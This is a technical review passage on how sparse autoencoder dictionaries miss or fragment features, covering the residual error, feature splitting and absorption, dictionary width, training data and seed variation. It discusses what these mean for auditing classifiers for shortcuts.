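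In *FoGConcept* (2026), an ordinary TopK SAE was enough. The paper's model detects freezing of gait, a sudden inability to step, from wearable motion sensors. Its SAE has 2,048 features, 32 of them active at a time, and explains 99.76% of the variance. The reconstruction preserved nearly all the information relevant to the task. An auditor would still need to check which information the classifier uses, because a reconstruction can keep enough information to get the right answer but lose a redundant shortcut.

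### What the residual consists of

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most detailed study of the residual itself. "Dark matter" means the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined 329 publicly available SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They used 150,000 of the remaining activations, about 247,000 in total, to fit their formulas and the rest to test them.

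First they asked whether a linear formula can predict the residual from the activation. They looked for the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to r(x), along with a constant offset, and divided the residual accordingly:

r(x) = Bx + remainder

They call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. If an SAE has no feature for one direction u, perpendicular to all the others, its residual is always (u · x)u, which a fixed matrix reproduces exactly. If a TopK SAE instead drops whichever property is weakest on each input, its residual depends on a ranking, and no single matrix can reproduce it fully. The missing shortcut in the worked example would be entirely linear error.

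R², the share of the residual vector's variance that the formula predicts, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as the dictionary became wider or L0 rose. Engels and colleagues interpret the higher values as a sign that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. Shrinkage is not the main explanation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the formula were only correcting their length, Bx would point in the same direction as x, and the cosine between the two was around 0.5.

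The length of the residual was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation predicted the residual's squared length with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Except in the first few layers, predictions using only the token, the number of active features or the length of the activation were much less accurate. SAEs therefore fail on particular kinds of activation, which are largely predictable from the activation itself.

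Larger SAEs also have high reconstruction error on much the same tokens as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a constant. The predictions were good overall but became less accurate as the difference in width grew. If a classifier's shortcut occurs mainly on inputs that one dictionary reconstructs badly, an auditor can't count on a wider dictionary to reconstruct them well. The test compares only the sizes of the errors, though, so the larger SAE may be missing different properties on those tokens.

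In the middle layers studied, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear share seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 near 60, they fitted a curve to the total unexplained share, which Shi and colleagues give as:

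unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

By this formula, going from 16,384 features to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. If the curve continues beyond the widths Shi and colleagues measured, no width would bring it below 18.6%. They point out that this floor is an extrapolation and not a proven limit on every method.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left more variance unexplained (59%, against 54% for the other), and its features scored about five points lower on an automated test of interpretability. This fits their hypothesis that the nonlinear error contains fewer properties that a larger SAE could still learn. The nonlinear error still affects the language model's performance, though. When they added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model regained performance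 roughly in proportion to how much of the activation they had restored.

Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A slower, more accurate encoder lowered the total unexplained share by 3 to 5%, almost entirely by reducing the linear part. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Changing the training data may help more with the linear part, since *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller and less linearly predictable error on such text.

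Shi and colleagues caution that the R² for the vector is an average over coordinates whose variances can differ a lot, so it is not necessarily the share of the residual's total variance that is predicted. The paper's summary that about half of the error vector is predictable is therefore only approximate. They add that the remainder is whatever this linear formula misses, and need not consist of nonlinear properties. Predicting the residual also doesn't make it readable, because B is a large matrix and its outputs are unnamed.

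### Different quantities called dark matter

Researchers have since used "dark matter" for several quantities that are easy to confuse. Shi and colleagues distinguish them by what they count:

| What is counted | Reported result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | At most 35% unexplained | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Variance of the activation, at unlimited width | 18.6% unexplained (extrapolated) | Gemma 2 9B |
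| Paths of influence from input to output | 39% of weighted influence passes through residuals | An 18-layer language model |
| Prompts | About three quarters lack a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The third row comes from a graph of how features affect one another and the output. The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but predicts what several layers compute instead of reconstructing one activation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 63%. Some of the improvement with the cross-layer version may come from its shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to include a residual. The fourth row depends on the researchers' own judgement of which explanations were satisfying.

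No formula converts one of these numbers into another, or into the residual's share of the classifier's score, which is the quantity that matters for a shortcut audit. If an SAE leaves 20% dark matter, the residual's share of the score could be near zero or well over half.

### Keeping the residual or deleting it

Correction methods treat the residual in two ways. If a method changes some strengths from f_i to f_i′ and keeps the residual, the edited activation is:

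x + Σ (f_i′ − f_i) v_i

The reconstruction error r(x) cancels out, so only the edited features change. If the method instead passes on the edited reconstruction alone, the result is the same vector minus r(x).

SHIFT keeps the residual, so it doesn't remove any part of a shortcut that lies there. In the worked example, an auditor using SHIFT would find nothing to ablate, and the shortcut would still account for 61% of the score's variance. The biography experiment is mildly reassuring, because the retrained classifier's accuracy on gender was close to chance even though its activations still included the residuals. But profession predicted the training labels as well as gender did, so the classifier may have ignored gender because profession was easier to use, even if the residuals still contained some information about gender.

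The methods of Ahsan et al. and Yalavarthi et al. pass on only the reconstruction, which deletes the part of the activation that no feature describes. In the worked example, this would remove the shortcut by accident. If the dictionary had missed the intended property instead, the same step would remove that property.

Yalavarthi and colleagues tested DIAL with SAEs of different quality on CLIP's larger model. Without correction, average accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.7% and worst-group accuracy was 31.9%.

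| Reconstruction loss | Waterbirds: average / worst (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 72.0 / 41.5 |
| 0.075 | 75.2 / 49.3 |
| 0.019 | 82.0 / 68.5 |

With the SAE that had the worst reconstruction, the classifier lost almost 12 points of average accuracy, as expected if deleting the residual also deleted information about the birds. On CelebA, a reconstruction loss of 0.44 made little difference to accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because the SAEs also seem to differ in design and training data. Judging by identical scores elsewhere in the paper, the first is a TopK variant and the second was trained only on the small Waterbirds dataset. DIAL also treats the residual inconsistently. It chooses its settings by scoring edits to the original embedding, which includes the residual, but starts the final correction from the reconstruction, which omits it.

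*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) includes a cleaner comparison, in an image generator from which an editing method had erased the concept "cat". The experiment used SAE features to try to restore the concept, while degrading one dictionary until the variance it explained fell from 78% to 47%. The recovery score stayed between 0.77 and 0.89 at every dictionary quality when the residual was kept. When the residual was deleted, the score was between 0.70 and 0.95 as long as the dictionary explained at least 66% of the variance, but only 0.36 when it explained 47%. The experiment covered one concept, one erasure method and one degraded dictionary, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

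Deleting the residual can hurt performance more than editing the features helps. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, worked with a detector that looks for defects in product photographs by comparing each image patch with the most similar patch from defect-free examples. They trained small SAEs, with 64 features and four active at a time, on the differences between the matched patches. A language model then labelled each feature as a sign of a defect, a distraction such as lighting, or uncertain.

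Before any feature was edited, the detector's average ROC-AUC over 40 product categories was 0.872 with the residual and 0.837 without it. Suppressing the distracting features while keeping the residual raised the average to 0.881. Deleting the residual therefore lowered the score about four times as much as suppressing the features raised it. De Santis and colleagues kept the residual deliberately, partly because it may contain evidence of defects that were absent from the SAE's training images. For the same reason, it may contain information about unknown shortcuts, which an auditor would want to remove.

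### Removing the errors from a circuit

Marks and colleagues tested the importance of residuals more directly in an experiment on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They built feature circuits for this behaviour, which are sets of features and the connections between them that together produce it. They treated each SAE's residual as another part of the circuit, called an error node, and estimated its effect the same way as a feature's.

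Let m be the model's average preference for the correct verb. To measure how much of this preference a circuit C accounts for, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the full model. A circuit with fewer than 100 features and error nodes in total recovered more than half of the performance.

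Removing the error nodes of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP components did less damage. These SAEs leave 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained, so a small share of the variance was essential to the behaviour.

The residuals were not enough by themselves. Ablating only a few features from a circuit eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every residual left in place. An auditor who ablated those features would have seen the effect. A shortcut might behave differently, since it can lie mostly in the residual while the features represent other properties.

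It is also hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing information and how much from feeding the later layers unusual activations. Engels and colleagues describe one researcher's finding that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed a language model more than random changes of the same size did. They also describe two later studies in which this difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. A fair test of the residual's importance therefore needs random changes towards real activations as a control.

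### Measuring what the dictionary misses

In defense of SAEs, this gap can be measured, unlike a concept missing from an auditor's list. The auditor can subtract the reconstruction from the activation to get the exact residual r for every input. For a linear classifier with weights w, the residual contributes w · r to the score, which the auditor can compute without labels for the shortcut. If this term's share of the score's variance is 1%, the auditor has good reason to concentrate on the features, but if it is 61%, the audit is incomplete whatever the features show.

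The auditor can also treat w · r as one extra, unnamed feature. Looking at the images where it is highest and lowest might reveal a shortcut such as a coloured patch or a water background. This would work best when the dictionary misses one dominant shortcut. When it misses several, their contributions are added together and can cancel. For example, if two missed shortcuts add 2 and −2 to the score of the same image, their total contribution to w · r is zero.

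For a classifier with more layers after the SAE, there is no exact sum, but the auditor can run the model with and without the residual or estimate its effect from gradients. Marks and colleagues used gradients when they ranked features, and found that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. They suggest using this share as a measure of SAE quality. De Santis and colleagues measured the effect by deleting the residual, and Engels and colleagues by adding back each part of it.

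Training a probe on the residual can show which information the dictionary missed. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) does something similar with an image classifier. It predicts when the classifier will make a mistake by comparing each image's SAE residual with those of other images in the same class. The SAE had 6,144 features and left 26.2% of the variance unexplained. Its residual predicted mistakes with a ROC-AUC of 0.726, where guessing would give 0.5. The residual from principal component analysis (PCA), with 256 components and similar reconstruction quality, did better, at 0.766.

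So the residual isn't just noise, though this doesn't identify the property responsible for the mistakes. The paper's explanation for the SAE's lower score is that its active features change from image to image. Two residuals from the same class can therefore have different parts of the activation removed, which makes them hard to compare. A linear probe might miss a shortcut for the same reason.

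Training a probe for a particular shortcut, such as bandages, requires labels, so the auditor has to think of bandages first. A probe trained to predict the classifier's own score from the residual doesn't require a list of possible shortcuts. But it could succeed by using information that the features also represent. Only w · r or an intervention can show that the classifier uses what is in the residual.

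### Completeness scores

An older way to check for gaps is to ask whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the task. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed such a score in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

The accuracy from the concepts comes from training a second network to turn the concept strengths back into an activation, then running the rest of the model on that activation. A score near 1 means the concepts contain enough information to match the model's accuracy.

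Completeness can be high even when the dictionary has no feature for the shortcut a classifier uses. Suppose a bird classifier uses only the background, and the test set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of them on a matching background. The classifier's accuracy is 95%. If the dictionary has features for the birds but none for the background, the network that maps features back to activations can learn to produce a "water" activation whenever the features indicate a waterbird. The accuracy from the concepts is then 100%, and completeness is (1 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 1.11, which is above the perfect score of 1.

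Using the SAE's own decoder instead of the second network fixes this case. The reconstruction would contain no information about the background, so the classifier would give every image the same label and completeness would be zero. But a classifier that uses both the bird and the background could keep most of its accuracy when the reconstruction omits the background, because the two agree on most images. To detect this, the auditor would need images where they disagree, which may not exist. The term w · r avoids this problem because it measures how much the residual contributes to each score, even when the predicted class would stay the same.

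Marks and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean how well the model performs after they remove a circuit. A low value means that the circuit left little out. Their faithfulness measure is closer to the score of Yeh and colleagues, but it compares behaviour inside the model and uses no second network that could translate one property into another.

### Decompositions without a residual

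Neurons leave no part of the activation undescribed. The entries of the activation vector describe it completely, so the score is exactly the sum of each entry times its weight. The same is true of PCA when every component is kept. But neurons are hard to interpret. In the grammar experiment, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 neurons, compared with fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits. Marks and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because a single error node is a whole vector. But they also gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons, because they could make sense of almost none of them.

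Even with a complete set of components, an auditor can miss a shortcut by not examining all of them. In the work that introduced class-wise neural PCA, only ten components per class were examined. But the auditor knows how much each unexamined component contributes to the score and can start with the largest. Class-wise neural PCA also scales the activations by the classifier's weights before finding components. In the worked example, this scaling would rank the missing shortcut first, with a variance of 50 against 32 for the intended property.

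## How dictionary size and training data decide which features are learned

Whether a shortcut gets its own feature or ends up in the residual depends mainly on how much that feature would lower the training loss, because the dictionary can hold only a fixed number of features.

### What a place in the dictionary is worth

Suppose a property is present in a share p of the activations and adds a vector of length a to each of them, along a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature for the property, each of those activations has an extra squared error of a². A feature that rebuilds the vector exactly lowers the average loss by:

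saving = p × a²

If a shortcut occurs in one activation in 10,000 with a = 2, its feature saves 0.0001 × 4 = 0.0004.

Splitting a common feature can reduce the error more than adding a feature for the shortcut. Suppose water appears in 5% of activations at strength 1, but its direction differs slightly between lakes and the sea. A single water feature pointing halfway between the two directions is about 8 degrees off in either case, which leaves a squared error of 0.02 each time water appears. Replacing it with separate lake and sea features reduces the average squared error by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which is 2.5 times the reduction from adding the shortcut's feature. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, training therefore favours the split.

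This calculation doesn't use the classifier's weights, so it would favor the split even if the shortcut added 10 to the score wherever it occurs and the difference between lakes and the sea added nothing.

Sparsity constraints further shrink the reduction in loss from learning a rare feature. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the reduction becomes p(a − λ/2)². If λ = 1, the shortcut's feature lowers the loss by only 0.000225, and a feature for a property weaker than λ/2 doesn't lower it at all. With TopK, a new feature replaces the weakest feature that would otherwise have fired. If that feature had strength b, the reduction is about p(a² − b²).

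These formulas give the lowest loss possible at a given width, which training doesn't always reach. A dictionary can lack a feature for a shortcut even when some of its features never fire.

### Tests with known directions

Nobody can count how many of a real classifier's properties a dictionary missed, because there is no complete list of the properties the classifier represents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The rarest direction occurred in roughly one activation in 316,000 and the most common in one in 16, with equal numbers of directions in each tenfold range of frequency between them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

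All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK recovered only 7 to 9%. (TopK limits the number of active features for each activation, while BatchTopK limits the average number over a batch.) Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

The lengths in this test were similar, so the value of a feature depended mostly on its frequency. The most common 8% of directions accounted for about 55% of all activity, and the rarer half accounted for 0.7%. A dictionary could leave out 1,600 directions and lose less than 1% of the variance. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how many directions are missing. It was the same for the design that recovered 43% of directions as for those that recovered 7 to 9%.

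Sparse autoencoders can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. Korznikov and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which every direction was active in 0.625% of the activations. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the unequal frequencies in the first version explain why it recovered only 43% there. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

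A design's performance also depends on the artificial data used to test it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five designs on 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. This space is less crowded, but some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general one is present. The dictionaries had 4,096 features, since SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer features than there are properties to find.

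Chanin and Garriga-Alonso graded each feature as a detector of the direction it matched best, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the direction's occurrences on which the feature fires). Matryoshka SAEs, which had done badly in the other test, scored highest among the SAEs at about 0.88, despite explaining relatively little variance. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97. The score doesn't measure completeness, because it leaves out directions without a matching feature. With 4,096 features, at least three quarters of the directions have no feature of their own.

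### Narrow dictionaries can merge a shortcut with the label

When the dictionary has too few features to represent every property separately, training can also assign one feature to several properties that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. Shortcuts are especially prone to this because a shortcut is, by definition, correlated with the label.

In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, about 22% of the training images show a waterbird on water, 3.8% a landbird on water, and 1.2% a waterbird on land. Suppose that "water" and "waterbird" each add a vector of length 1, in perpendicular directions, and that the dictionary has room for only one feature to represent them. A feature for water alone leaves a squared error of 1 on every waterbird image, which averages to about 0.23 over the training set. A merged feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs both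 exactly when they occur together and leaves an error of 0.5 when only one is present, which averages to 0.025.

The merged feature gives a much lower loss, but an auditor can't use it to ablate the background without also ablating the bird. A second dictionary entry would allow separate features, but it would reduce the loss by only the remaining 0.025. If the two properties always occurred together, as chest drains and collapsed lungs do in the X-ray training set, a second entry wouldn't reduce the loss at all.

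### What a wider dictionary adds

A wider dictionary has room for less valuable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied what fills the extra room, using eight SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If a feature improved the reconstruction, it contained information that the narrower SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the narrower SAE already represented the same information, which the combined dictionary now counted twice.

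Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Shi and colleagues instead counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with the SAE half as wide. The other 879 mostly represented what the narrower SAE already had, often in more detail. The researchers report that adding all the new features reduced the squared error by about 10%. They also point out that the similarities form a continuous range, so the count depends on the threshold.

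One of the new features fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrower SAE had no similar feature, and its average squared error was 3.29 where this feature fired and 2.70 elsewhere. In the wider SAE, the errors were 2.52 and 2.23. The missing feature therefore increased the narrower SAE's error on these inputs, although the wider SAE also reconstructed them somewhat less accurately than other inputs.

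Larger dictionaries reduce reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. Going from 768 to 98,304 features lowered the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling lowered it by only 6%. Part of the remaining error, including much of its nonlinear part, may not shrink as the dictionary grows.

Rare concepts can require very wide dictionaries. *Decoding Dark Matter* cites a rule of thumb, from SAEs trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of about a billion features. The saving formula predicts roughly this if concepts are equally strong and their frequency falls in proportion to their rank, so that the millionth concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. The widest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs had 34 million features, of which only about 12 million ever fired. According to *Resurrecting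 the Salmon*, it had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could list them all.

Even if a dictionary has no feature for a concept, a combination of broader features can identify it. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together can identify New York City. But an auditor who reads features one at a time would not see that a classifier relies on the combination. A shortcut that produces a large vector can also be learned as a feature at a lower frequency than the rule suggests.

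Extra width can also produce features that combine simpler ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a narrow dictionary has three features for shape and three for colour. A wider one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that each coloured shape needs one active feature instead of two. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E", among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody tested whether the language model itself uses these parts.

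A combined feature could mislead an auditor about how often a classifier uses a shortcut. In the Waterbirds example, reconstructing a waterbird on water takes either two features at strength 1 or one combined feature at strength 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower with the combined feature. A large enough dictionary could have features for "waterbird on water", "water" and "waterbird". The "water" feature would then fire only on the 184 or so images of landbirds on water, which are 15% of the images with a water background. An auditor who judged the background's role from that feature alone would miss the other 85%.

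### Shortcuts spread over many features

Feature splitting replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as in the lake and sea example. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, a single San Francisco feature at a width of 1 million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Both are easy to recognise, and an auditor looking for the letter would probably find them.

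Other splits are harder to spot. Shi and colleagues describe a study of GPT-2 Small in which a simple property, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten features. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Such features need not correspond to distinctions the model makes. In the same study, on artificial data drawn from only two round clusters of points, a dictionary with 1,000 random features achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two features, for a wide range of sparsity penalties.

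Feature splitting weakens the methods for finding shortcuts because each resulting feature has only part of the shortcut's effect. SHIFT keeps features whose average effect on the loss exceeds 0.1. If a single feature for a shortcut would have an effect of 0.5, splitting it evenly into ten gives each an effect of 0.05. All ten fall below the threshold, so an auditor would never see any of them.

The same happens to the correlations that Ahsan and colleagues used to choose features for ablation. Suppose half of the labelled images contain the shortcut, and each of m features fires with equal strength on a different 1/m of those images. The correlation of each feature with the shortcut is then:

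ρ = 1 / √(2m − 1)

The correlation is 1 when a single feature represents the shortcut, but only 0.23 for each feature when ten split it evenly. In a sample of 100 images, about 1% of unrelated features would also reach 0.23 by chance. Since the method ablates only the top 1% of features, it could easily miss some of the ten, and each one missed would leave the shortcut intact on a tenth of the images that contain it.

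An auditor who has labels for the property can check for feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split. This check doesn't work for a shortcut that nobody has named, because there are no labels for it.

### Features that stay silent where their name applies

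Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and its name seems right. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S".

To check whether the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature mattered, they asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the model's score for "S", relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, according to Shi and colleagues, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect.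 On this word, the "short" feature was therefore providing the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature would normally provide.

The sparsity penalty favours this whenever one property always implies another. Suppose 2% of a classifier's skin-lesion images contain an orange patch and 8% contain a patch of another colour, and that "patch" and "orange" add perpendicular vectors of length 1. With one feature for each property, an orange patch activates both, and the total feature strength averages 0.08 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.120 per image.

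Alternatively, the second feature can point halfway between "patch" and "orange" and rebuild both vectors by itself at strength 1.41. The encoder gives the "patch" feature a negative weight on orange, which keeps that feature at zero on images with both. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average total strength falls to 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41 = 0.108.

Chanin and colleagues observed the same outcome in a small experiment with four artificial directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific direction occurred only with a more general one, the feature for the general direction fired only when the specific one was absent.

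In the patch example, the images that activate the "patch" feature most strongly would all show patches, so its name would look correct. But ablating it would not change how the classifier uses orange patches, which are a fifth of all patches. Absorption might explain why some of the well-named features in Tian and colleagues' study did not fire on texts that fit them. To detect the problem, an auditor has to collect images with patches of many kinds and check whether the feature fires on all of them.

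Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They measured how often the general features did not activate on a word that a linear probe classified correctly, while one other feature clearly determined the model's answer. The average rate reached about 35% in some SAEs. The true rate may be higher, because the measure misses cases in which several features together determine the answer or the general feature activates weakly. But the measured rate also depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and they tested only the task of identifying a word's first letter.

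Absorption became more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. A dictionary wide enough to include a rare shortcut can therefore have less reliable general features. Chanin and colleagues doubt that any choice of width or sparsity alone would solve the problem, but Matryoshka training reduces it.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths for each task. An auditor could start with the broad features of a narrow dictionary, then examine the features that appear only in a wider one, beginning with those that contribute most to the classifier's score. This could still miss some features, but it would include features that a single dictionary might have left out.

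### The data used to train the dictionary

The p in the saving formula is the property's frequency in the SAE's training data, which may differ from the classifier's. In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, about 41% of the images had a coloured patch. In a general collection of photographs, such patches might appear in one image in a million. With a = 2, a patch feature would save about 1.6 if the SAE were trained on the archive and 0.000004 if it were trained on the general collection. Training the SAE on the classifier's own data can therefore help it learn a feature for a shortcut more than using a much wider dictionary would.

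In language models, the choice of training data appears to affect which features an SAE learns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a finding that SAEs trained on a general corpus lacked features for a chat model's refusal to answer, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

For the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained JumpReLU SAEs on one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers (roughly 50 million tokens). On clinical text of this kind, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. Part of this advantage may come from the uniform question-and-answer format, which the general SAEs had not specialised in.

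The clinical SAEs' features also look more useful for a medical audit than Gemma Scope's. Examples from the clinical SAEs include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear, while those from Gemma Scope on the same text include the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". But the researchers selected both sets of examples and didn't test whether the clinical features reveal shortcuts in a classifier.

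A domain-specific dictionary takes fairly little data to train. Each clinical SAE needed 49 million tokens, about a tenth of what Korznikov and colleagues used for each of theirs. But every combination of model, layer and domain needs a new dictionary. Even a different random seed can change some of the features, so someone has to name and test them again each time. A small corpus also contains few examples of rare properties. One that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times in the clinical data.

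### A specialised dictionary applied to the biographies

*Decoding Dark Matter* describes a compromise, which is to continue training a general SAE on text from the relevant domain. For the test with professors and nurses, the researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, then trained the existing Pythia-70M SAEs further on it. They applied SHIFT with the original and the specialised dictionaries.

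They also tested smaller dictionaries, made by keeping only the first 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 features. The table gives results on the balanced test set, where lower gender accuracy indicates less use of the shortcut.

| Dictionary | Worst group (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group after retraining (%) | Gender after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, full | 76.0 | 54.0 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
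| Specialised, full | 88.5 | 53.4 | 89.5 | 51.9 |
| General, cut to one eighth | 48.6 | 68.2 | 57.1 | 68.8 |
| Specialised, cut to one eighth | 78.8 | 52.2 | 88.5 | 52.1 |

The difference between the two full dictionaries may reflect how the features were chosen as well as which dictionary was used. The figures for the general dictionary are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, whereas the specialised one used features chosen with the balanced labels. The difference almost disappears after retraining.

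With seven eighths of the general SAE's features removed, SHIFT left much of the gender information in place, and the retrained classifier used it again. Training the reduced dictionary further on 8 million relevant tokens fixed most of this without enlarging it. A general SAE trained at the smaller width from the start would probably have done better than an arbitrary eighth of a large one, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of width. It also doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised the relevant features, since they were selected using balanced labels.

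Nothing in the five biographies marked gender as the shortcut, so the auditor has to choose a domain but does not have to list possible shortcuts. The choice of domain still matters because the examples determine which text the search returns. In a similar experiment on physics, retrieval by keywords worked worse than retrieval by meaning when researchers tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format.

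The same paper also changes the training loss so that rare, badly reconstructed activations count for more:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero, and it approaches the largest loss in the batch as t increases. Suppose 9,999 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. Their average is 1.0004, so reducing the one high loss would barely change it. With t = 10, the tilted loss is 4.08, and that one activation gets almost all the weight in the gradient.

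In a small language model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. The loss helps the SAE learn rare features, but it doesn't favor the ones that matter to the classifier, because it prioritizes a rare shortcut only if the SAE reconstructs it badly.

### Data in which the shortcut and the label come apart

An SAE trained only on the classifier's data may not learn separate features for the shortcut and the label, because the two are correlated in that data. If Marks and colleagues had trained their SAEs only on the biased set of male professors and female nurses, a single "female nurse" feature would have reconstructed activations as well as separate "female" and "nurse" features. In The Pile, gender and profession presumably appear in other combinations often enough to make separate features worthwhile.

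This might be one reason Yalavarthi and colleagues got worse results on Waterbirds with the SAE they seem to have trained only on that dataset. The SAE's poorer reconstruction could also explain the worse results.

An auditor therefore needs data in which the shortcut is common but doesn't always accompany the label. If the shortcut is known, the auditor can collect or create such images, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. If it is unknown, the best option may be to combine the classifier's data with images of the same kind from other sources, such as other hospitals, where the correlations are likely to differ.

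A dictionary cannot learn a feature for a property that is absent from all of its training data, whatever its width or loss function. If a hospital starts printing a new label on its X-rays after the audit, the classifier may respond to the label, but the dictionary has no feature for it. The response would end up in the residual or activate features with unrelated names. The "make sure" example suggests a partial safeguard. If the reconstruction error rises on new images, the dictionary may be missing something in them, and the auditor can look at those images first.

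## How the random seed changes the dictionary

Two training runs with the same model, data, width and loss function can produce different dictionaries. Training starts from random weights, generated from a number called the seed, and improves them in small steps. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the SAE loss has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change would improve. The starting weights help determine which one a run reaches.

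### Comparing two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers match them by direction. The simplest rule is nearest matching. For each direction v_i in the first dictionary, it finds the most similar direction u_j in the second:

s_i = max over j of cos(v_i, u_j)

Several features can have the same nearest match. One-to-one matching instead gives each feature a different partner, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the first dictionary has two water features, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to the only water feature in the second. Both count as found again under nearest matching, but only one does under one-to-one matching.

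The choice of matching rule usually makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both rules and got sets of matched features that overlapped by about 98%.

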